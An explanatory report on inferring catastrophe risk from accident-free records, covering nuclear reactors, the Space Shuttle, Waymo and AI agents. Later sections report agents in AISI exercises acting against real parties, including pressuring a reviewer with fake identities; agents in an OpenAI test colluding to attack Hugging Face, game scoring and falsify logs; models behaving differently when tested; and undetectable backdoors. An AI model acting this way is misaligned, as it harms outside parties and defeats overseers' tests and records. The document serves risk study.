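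Ammann's programme is starting with cybersecurity, concentrating for now on systems whose environment is mostly other software. She cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a piloted helicopter. Verifying large systems has historically taken too much work, but she hopes AI will change that. Her programme's tools should eventually be able to express an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

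The plan also includes monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicted, so that a backup controller can take over when the two differ. This protects against a wrong model only if the error becomes visible before the damage occurs. If the agent silently stopped the nightly backup, for example, the error might not become visible in time.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) make this explicit by splitting the probability of a catastrophe in two. With A for "the argument is sound" and C for a catastrophe,

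p = P(A) · P(C | A) + P(not A) · P(C | not A)

The analyst's calculation supplies only P(C | A). In the fault tree with independent safeguards, this was one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, such as a missing sequence of events, and that the catastrophe rate would then be one in 1,000. The formula gives

p = 0.999 · 0.000000001 + 0.001 · 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

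The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Adding safeguards to the tree until the calculated figure fell to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Lowering the total much would require a more reliable argument, or evidence about what happens if the argument fails.

Allowing a serious flaw in only one of every 1,000 analyses is a demanding standard for arguments about a new kind of system. The probability P(C | not A) is even harder to estimate, because the analyst has to say how dangerous the system is if the analysis is wrong.

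Ordinary sampling helps here. Suppose that, before any tasks were run, each of two possible flaws had a one in 1,000 chance of existing. A flaw that causes a catastrophe in one task out of 1,000 would almost certainly show up within 10,000 tasks, so after that many clean tasks it adds less than one in 20 billion to the estimated risk of the next task. A flaw that causes a catastrophe in one task out of 10,000 has a 37% chance of leaving the same record clean. It still adds 37 in a billion, far more than the risk the calculation itself gives. A million clean tasks would all but rule out that flaw too, but not one that only affects situations missing from the record.

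### Bounding harm over many world models

Another response to doubt about the model is to use many models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a guard that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guard uses a set of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. It also assigns each theory a posterior probability, which is the theory's weight given all observations so far.

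Suppose the agent wants to delete a volume that appears to have a second copy, and the guard considers three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of catastrophic loss |
|---|---|---|
| The second copy is complete | About 99% | 1 in a billion |
| The second copy is out of date | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The "copy" is only a link to the same volume | 1 in 50,000 | 50% |

Weighting each theory's risk by its posterior probability gives an average risk of about one in 50,000. That average is the right figure for betting, but it is not an upper bound on the real risk, which is 50% if the third theory is true.

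Bengio and colleagues therefore look for the most dangerous theory that is still plausible, and use its prediction as the bound. How implausible a theory must be before the guard can ignore it follows from a property of Bayesian updating. If the true theory generates the observations, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average as data come in. It follows that

P(the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ · π) ≤ δ

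where π is the true theory's prior probability and δ is the accepted chance of error. With a prior of one in 1,000 and δ = 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory's posterior always stays at or above one in 100,000. The guard can then take the highest risk predicted by any theory above that level. In the example, the third theory is above it, so the bound is 50% and the guard blocks the deletion, although the deletion is very probably harmless.

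This bound holds at every step at once, even if the observations are not independent. However, the set must include the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, from the beginning, with a prior that is not too small. A larger set is more likely to include such a theory, but it also spreads the prior more thinly and contains more theories that predict harm, so the guard will block more harmless actions. Someone also has to define harm within every theory and calculate the posteriors. Calculating them exactly is infeasible for any rich set of theories, so a practical guard would have to approximate them, and the guarantee would no longer hold if the approximation pushed the true theory below the cut-off.

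A missing theory causes the same problem as a missing branch in the fault tree. Suppose a backup job depends on a server's old name, but none of the guard's theories includes that job. The guard could then bound the probability of harm from renaming the server at one in a billion, and observing more successful renamings would not reveal the mistake until somebody checked the backups.

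## How have the two approaches fared against real accidents?

If a fault tree leaves out a cause, analysts may discover the omission only through an accident. Nuclear power and the Space Shuttle have long enough records to test experts' published risk figures. Driverless cars are newer, but they have covered enough miles for a partial comparison.

### Core melts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk from American nuclear power stations. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on it over three years. They had to calculate the risk because the operating record was too short to measure it. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) without a core melt, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. By the rule of three, that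 record is compatible with any rate up to one melt in 67 reactor-years.

Rasmussen's team used fault trees and event trees, and put the rate at about one in 20,000. They estimated that their accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. Their summary said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the summary presented such figures with more confidence than the limited data justified.

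An outside review later called the uncertainties "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, disagreed, arguing from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. But it takes about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000. Even by 2012, the world's reactors had accumulated only 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012).

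*General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in 1,300. It compares this with calculated rates of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Manufacturers have claimed even lower rates for newer designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites one in 1.6 million for one design and about one in two million for another.

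### Eleven melts or three accidents

The observed rate depends on what counts as a melt. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in slides for *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), count melts that released nothing outside the reactor unit. Their list includes small early reactors as well as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The table shows how the definition affects the comparison, using 14,400 reactor-years throughout and assuming that events are independent.

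| What is counted | Number | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core | 11 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2.9 billion | 1 in 2.7 million |
| The same, with Fukushima as one event | 9 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 49,000 |
| Cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 63 |
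| Those three accidents, each counted once | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |

The first row seems to rule out both calculated rates. The last row is compatible with one in 10,000 and is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed.

The result also depends on which reactors are counted. The 1975 study covered only pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, and five of the 11 melts happened in those. It was also about American plants, and Three Mile Island is the only American melt on the list since 1975. If about 100 plants ran for 30 years at the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt would be 14%. So the American record alone is too short to show that the study was wrong.

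Fukushima is hard to count because its three meltdowns had one cause, a tsunami that disabled the backup power of several reactors at once. If three particular reactors each had an independent one in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year, the chance of all three melting down that year would be one in eight trillion. Counting the meltdowns as three independent events exaggerates the evidence against the calculated rate, but counting them as one event leaves out the fact that a single cause can destroy several reactors.

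### Do lessons change the rate?

Researchers also disagree about how to forecast from the record. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that the usual methods assume independence, and use a model that gives recent years more weight. In a simple version, each past year loses a fifth of its weight annually. A fleet of 400 reactors then has an effective record of 2,000 reactor-years, so three core melts in one year add 3/2,000, or about one in 670, to the estimated rate per reactor-year. An ordinary average over the full record would rise by only about a third.

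In their own model, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. A model like this responds quickly when safety gets worse, but it also quickly reduces the weight of past accidents. In the simple version, the three Fukushima melts would have about a tenth of their original weight after ten years.

*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) uses Bayesian methods to conclude, with very high confidence, that the accident record rules out the industry's calculations. For example, if an analyst starts out 99.9% sure that the accident rate is one in a million per reactor-year, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a rate of one in 5,000, then after three accidents in 14,400 reactor-years the analyst should be 99.8% sure of the higher rate. The evidence against a calculated rate of one in 10,000 is much weaker, as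 the table shows.

Because melts are rare, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, count a broader class of events and measure each by its cost. From 1990 to 2011, events that cost at least $20 million happened about once in 300 reactor-years. In a summary on the Rising Powers Initiative website of their study of 216 events, they estimate a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, with 388 reactors running. That is one event per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years, which is lower than the observed melt rate because most melts cost far less than Fukushima. The estimate predicts the largest events from many smaller ones, so it has the weaknesses of any tail extrapolation.

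The nuclear industry can reply that engineers learn from each accident, so past core melts say little about current reactors. Sovacool notes in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* that the accident rate fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl, and he, Wheatley and Sornette write in a summary that accidents are becoming less frequent but more severe. But *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found few or no learning effects, depending on which list of accidents it used. It had to rely on lists from a newspaper and from Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't publish one. Raju says his conclusion holds for any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied over time and between regions.

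It would take many years without an accident to show that reactors had become safer. If 400 reactors ran for 15 years without a core melt, the upper bound on the melt rate would be one in 2,000 reactor-years, which is too high to show any improvement on a rate of one in 4,800. Learning from accidents also doesn't justify the original calculations, which were about reactors before those lessons were learned.

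### Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew in January 1986, after 24 successful Shuttle flights. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that, at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

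The 24 successes could not support the managers' figure. The 95% upper bound was

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

or about 12% per flight. A Shuttle with a one in 100 chance of being lost on each flight would complete 24 flights 79% of the time. Someone who thought beforehand that the engineers and the managers were equally likely to be right should have been only 56% confident in the managers after those flights. The loss on the 25th flight should then have cut that confidence to about 0.1%.

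NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is about one loss in 68 flights, with an uncertainty range from about one in 380 to one in 22. The engineers' figure is within this range. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The official figure was wrong, but its failure wasn't a fair test of probabilistic risk assessment. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* explains that NASA had preferred to rely on careful design instead of quantitative risk analysis. A NASA paper, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, says the agency gave up such analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and might alarm the public. When analysts applied the method to the Shuttle after *Challenger*, they estimated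 roughly one loss in 100 flights. NASA then lost one Shuttle in the remaining 110 flights, which fits the estimate well, although a single loss is also compatible with rates from one in 2,100 to one in 24.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* later recalculated the risk of the early flights using NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience. As collectSPACE reports, the chance of a catastrophe was one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16, including *Challenger*'s last. On these figures, NASA had a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. Even the engineers would have underestimated the risk of those flights by a factor of about ten.

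The recalculation is more informed than any estimate from the time, but it isn't a successful prediction, because the analysts already knew about both accidents. NASA also kept revising the model. Hamlin, who worked on it, says it is built from fault trees and event trees and changes as NASA learns more about the risks.

IEEE Spectrum lists a long history of erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster joints, which the original design had not allowed for. Managers then launched *Challenger* despite record low temperatures. An analyst who had studied the seals would have learned more about the danger than one who knew only that all 24 earlier flights had landed safely.

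### What Waymo's miles can measure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash record on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The page gives the difference between Waymo's crashes and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance, as a count and as a percentage. The approximate totals in this table are calculated from those two figures.

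| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's record is long enough to measure serious injuries. The upper bound after three crashes is about eight, still 87% below the human figure of 58.

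The record is still too short to measure deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

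Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The road record is not yet enough to confirm or refute these results.

The figures do test one way of estimating serious harm from lesser harm. About one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal in the human benchmark, compared with about one in 60 for Waymo. An analyst who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious or fatal ones instead of three. In this case the error would have overestimated the danger, but it shows that the ratio can differ between human and automated drivers.

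### Choosing the human driver

A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers, roads and crashes the analyst includes. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger cars in the areas where it operates. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location makes a large difference, since the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in its San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 in Phoenix.

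People also fail to report many crashes to the police. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without the correction, Waymo would report about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison less favourable to its cars.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi might prefer a comparison with sober professionals. Waymo says nobody publishes the mileage data needed to make that comparison across a wide range of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a narrower study by Chen and Shladover, who compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. It also describes an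 insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. Newer cars therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which lets it include every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal regulator. But without mileage it cannot measure how often crashes happen. It finds, as Waymo did earlier, that intersection crashes and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars. Quartz (2026) reports other reservations from analysts, including that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

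*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), by journalists at Understanding AI, reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The article also describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a motorway and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would exclude this crash, because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touches its car. The human benchmark has the same limits, but driverless cars may be more likely than people to cause crashes by stopping in strange places.

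### The pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

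Cruise hired the consultancy Exponent to investigate, and its engineers found three errors that led the car to keep moving. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

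Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, so the same behaviour could have looked safe in earlier crashes. It became dangerous only in a rare combination of circumstances that Cruise's earlier driving had not revealed. Someone counting crashes by severity could also miss the problem afterwards, because the sequence would appear as one crash with a serious injury, even though the taxi's decision to pull over caused further harm.

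A safety analyst could have anticipated the situation by asking what the car would do if it had hit someone and couldn't locate the person. But the analyst would also have needed to know that the car's errors could occur together.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the regulator, the company had not disclosed that the car moved forward after the impact. Koopman (2024), an engineer who analysed the investigation, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut its workforce by 24%. An estimate of expected losses based on earlier crashes would not have included any of these consequences.

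### Which estimate was closer?

The reactor and Shuttle records can be used to compare the error of a clean sample with the error of the published figure. The later rates in the table cover the whole record, and the reactor rate is a range because melts can be counted in different ways.

| | Clean record at the time | 95% upper bound from the record | Published figure | Rate seen later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
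| Reactors, 1975 | 200 reactor-years | 1 in 67 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 4,800 |
| Shuttle, before *Challenger* | 24 flights | 1 in 8.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 68 |

For reactors, the calculation was closer. It was 4 to 15 times too low, while the upper bound was 20 to 70 times too high. For the Shuttle, the upper bound was about eight times too high, and the managers' figure was about 1,500 times too low. A careful calculation can therefore be more useful than a short accident-free record, but a figure produced without proper analysis can be far worse.

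The upper bounds erred high because the samples were small, whereas the published figures were too low because people had left out ways for accidents to happen, underestimated their probabilities, or assumed that safeguards would fail independently.

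## When do past episodes stop representing future ones?

A count of past episodes can predict future ones only if past and future episodes are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a past episode with a future one would not change the probability of the whole sequence. This condition is weaker than independence. A million episodes that depend on the same backup software are exchangeable as long as the software stays the same, even if one hidden flaw could ruin many of them. They stop being exchangeable with future episodes if the company replaces the software, gives the agent new tools, or moves the agent from testing into real use.

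### New tasks and new tools

Suppose the company's agent has completed a million episodes without a catastrophe, and 300 of them used a tool that deletes storage volumes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million for the record as a whole, but only one in 100 for episodes that use the deletion tool. If staff start asking the agent to delete volumes in one task out of ten, the upper bound for the new mix of tasks is about

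0.1 · 0.01 + 0.9 · 0.000003 ≈ 0.001

That is more than 300 times the old bound, although the agent is no worse at any task. If the deletion tool is new, no recorded episode used it, so the bound for the new mix rises to about 10%.

The company can check for this by listing every tool the agent can use and counting the recorded episodes that used each one. The list won't reveal changes in how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. A million safe miles from the early years could then be out of date even if the car hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues add world events, seasonal patterns and new privacy rules, which can change the conversations that a developer is allowed to replay. Comparing near misses month by month would reveal only those changes common enough to affect the monthly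 rate.

### Ten runs out of 122

Testers often deliberately make conditions different from ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran hacking exercises on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

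Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact binomial interval of 4.5% to 13.5%. This interval accounts only for chance differences between runs under the same conditions with the same mix of models, and the rate depends heavily on that mix.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

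If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs, these rates would have produced an average of 3.4%.

To get a deployment rate, an analyst would also need to know s, the share of real episodes that happen under conditions like AISI's:

rate in use = s · (rate under test conditions) + (1 − s) · (rate under other conditions)

The public versions of these models don't run in the configuration that AISI tested, so s is close to zero for ordinary users. The overall rate for those users therefore depends almost entirely on the rate under other conditions, which the exercise did not measure. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, although some agents broke them even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

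The 8.2% figure is also a rate of unsanctioned actions, not catastrophes. AISI found no catastrophe in the 122 runs, so the upper bound on the catastrophe rate under these conditions is 2.4%.

AISI could find out how much each condition matters by repeating the exercise with one change at a time, such as leaving the classifiers on. If that cut the rate from 8% to 4%, AISI would need about 550 runs under each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

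### Recognising a test

AISI can't yet say when its agents understood they were acting on the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test. The answer would affect what we can predict from the 122 runs, because a model that recognises a test (called "evaluation awareness") may behave differently in it.

Williams and colleagues used two methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognizes when it is being tested. They had a separate copy of the model read each finished episode and judge whether it came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor search the original model's chain of thought for reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

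| Source of the episodes | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% |

The replayed conversations look much like real use on both measures, which removes one reason to distrust forecasts based on them. The conventional tests were easy to recognise, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. But the copy that recognised them was shown the whole episode and asked about it directly. The figures therefore show that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests, but not that it did so while working or that it behaved differently as a result, since a model can recognise a maths exam and still solve the problems in the usual way.

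The worst case is a model that misbehaves only in episodes it classifies as real. Suppose it passes 10,000 tests but classifies 99% of them as tests. Only the other 100 provide evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is 3% rather than 0.03%. If it classified only 5% as tests, as with the replayed conversations, the bound would stay close to 0.03%.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument formally. It points out that a model can behave differently in tests without identifying them with certainty, because its behaviour can depend on any systematic difference between tests and real use. The test results also look the same whether the model is acting strategically or has only learned habits that happen to fit the tests.

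Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more, so tests of the unaltered model may have made it look safer than it was. However, suppressing the features could also have affected its behaviour in other ways.

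*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that a model's ability to detect tests is only weakly related to changes in its behaviour, but the paper studied those changes in depth in only one model.

Models' statements about being tested are not a reliable measure of whether they recognise tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) built a detector from the internal activations of each of six openly available models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, each detector identified the test more than 70% of the time at its best layer, compared with 50% by guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and models were hardly more likely to mention being tested when the internal signal was stronger. When the researchers shifted the activations towards those the detector associated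 with tests, the models they tried generally mentioned tests more often. The researchers did not measure whether these models also misbehaved less.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise warns that monitoring a model's output will miss cases where the model recognizes a test and acts on that without mentioning it. A better check is to give the model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, then compare how often it misbehaves. A difference would show that those signs affect its behavior, but even if there is no difference, the model might still respond to signs that the testers didn't think to vary.

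### Triggers that testing cannot find

A model could also pass every test because its failure requires a secret input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a dishonest developer can build such a model. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm can plant a trigger using a digital signature, a code that anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

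1. The firm creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. It builds the public key and a signature check into the model.
3. For a customer who pays for the service, it changes a few minor digits in the loan application so that they contain a valid signature.
4. The model finds the signature and approves the loan.

A tester who can only submit applications and read the decisions can't feasibly find an application that this model and an honest model would decide differently, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that forgery is infeasible and that the tester has limited computing power. If a random application had a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a billion random tests would have about a three in 10³⁰ chance of finding one. But a customer with the firm's help would have a valid signature every time, so the failure rate in real use depends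 on how many customers pay the firm, which the tests can't measure. Importance sampling doesn't help, because the tester can't produce any example of the failure.

For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a tester with the training data and all the model's parameters can't feasibly detect the trigger. The developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These proofs rely on more specialised assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and neither type of model is a modern language model.

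The result also doesn't extend to every way of planting a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could recover the rule by repeating the training. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a tester who has never seen the failure doesn't have.

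Controlling how the model is made is a more useful check. The bank could supply the random numbers and require proof that the firm followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could work if the firm provides only computing power, but would be much harder if the bank also relies on the firm's expertise. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes weaken or remove a trigger without detecting it, but this depends on the mathematical structure of the correct answers.

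### Seven hundred agents, one attack

Even a fair sample contains less evidence than its size suggests if episodes affect each other or share a cause. Suppose n episodes fall into groups of m, and the outcomes of any two episodes in the same group have a correlation of ρ. If v is the variance of one outcome, the variance of a group's total is

m · v + m(m − 1) · ρ · v

This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent episodes. The average over all n episodes is therefore only as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

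effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, a million episodes count as about 91,000.

For rare catastrophes, ρ is roughly the chance that a second episode in the group ends in catastrophe if the first one did. In the earlier example of a million agents that share possibly flawed backup software, that chance is one in 1,000, so the effective sample size is about 1,000. A million clean episodes would still be good evidence that the current software is sound, but much weaker evidence about the next version, which might have its own flaw.

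An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how misleading it can be to count agents separately. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to find ways to fool the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

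Of the 1,200 agents, 58% joined the attack. If the agents were independent trials, the standard error of that rate would be 1.4 percentage points. But they shared information and gave each other work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. If the correlation between any two agents' outcomes were 0.5, to pick an illustrative value, all 1,200 would provide only about as much information about the rate as two independent agents.

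The rate also depends on which agents the analyst includes. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it, but at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched did. None of these figures predicts what a new group of agents would do, because that depends largely on whether they find a way to communicate. For predicting that, the whole experiment is closer to a single trial. One attack in one trial gives an interval from 5% to 100% for the probability of an attack, and METR studied this trial because an attack had happened.

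Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main model was an internal one, so even a reliable rate from this experiment would not be Sol's rate.

The agents also achieved things together that METR thinks they could not have achieved alone. A company that tested one agent at a time would therefore miss this kind of failure, however many tests it ran. Agents also affected each other in AISI's runs, where one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The interval from 4.5% to 13.5% is therefore probably too narrow.

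A company can look for dependence by comparing batches of episodes. Suppose it runs 100 batches of 100 tasks and sees an average of one bad command per batch. If the tasks were independent, the variance between batches would also be about one. A variance of ten would imply a correlation of about 0.09 between tasks in the same batch, and the 10,000 tasks would be only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. Catastrophes are too rare for this check, so the company has to use lesser failures, which may be less correlated with each other than catastrophes are.

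### Harm missing from the record

Many records include only the harm that somebody chose to report. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, collected nearly 700 cases of AI scheming from posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The website Claw Times reports that the rate rose fivefold over six months. But a collection of posts doesn't show how many episodes went well, or how many failures nobody posted about. If four times as many people were posting about their AI agents by the end of the period, a fivefold increase in cases would mean that cases per person posting rose by only 25%.

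Comparing two separate sources can help a company estimate how many harmful episodes it has missed. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 40 harmful episodes and staff report 30, with 12 appearing in both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 30 that staff reported, or 40%. If the two sources are independent, the monitor found about 40% of all harmful episodes, so there were about 100. The company has found 58 of them and missed about 42. If some kinds of harm are hard for both the monitor and the staff to notice, the true total is higher.

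Even a full log may contain mistakes or false entries. AISI discovered its incident because a general security monitor noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. In the OpenAI incident, METR found that agents had falsified some recorded results of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases METR saw were small, obvious tests of the technique, but its automatic search had missed several others. An analyst can guard against false entries by comparing the log with records the agent cannot change.

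Delayed harm also weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 episodes a day for 100 days without a visible catastrophe. If F(a) is the chance that a catastrophe becomes visible within a days of the episode that caused it, each episode of age a counts as only F(a) of a clean episode. With exponentially distributed delays that average 60 days, the million episodes count as about 513,000. With an average delay of a year, they count as about 125,000, and the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per episode is 24 in a million, compared with three in a million if harm were visible immediately.

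The company can't learn the length of the delay from a record with no catastrophes. It could instead take a random sample of old episodes and inspect the results, for example by trying to restore each team's data from its backups.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

A large enough catastrophe could leave no one to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates of the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts, because people can only observe histories in which someone survived.

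Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a giant impact that kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, 500 planets have no impact and 50 survive one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 9%, have an impact in their records, although the true chance was 50%. More generally, if P is the chance of an impact and Q is the chance that an impact kills everyone, the rate among survivors is too low by a factor of

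(1 − PQ) / (1 − Q)

This factor grows without limit as Q approaches 1. If every impact killed everyone, no surviving planet would have an impact in its record, however common impacts were.

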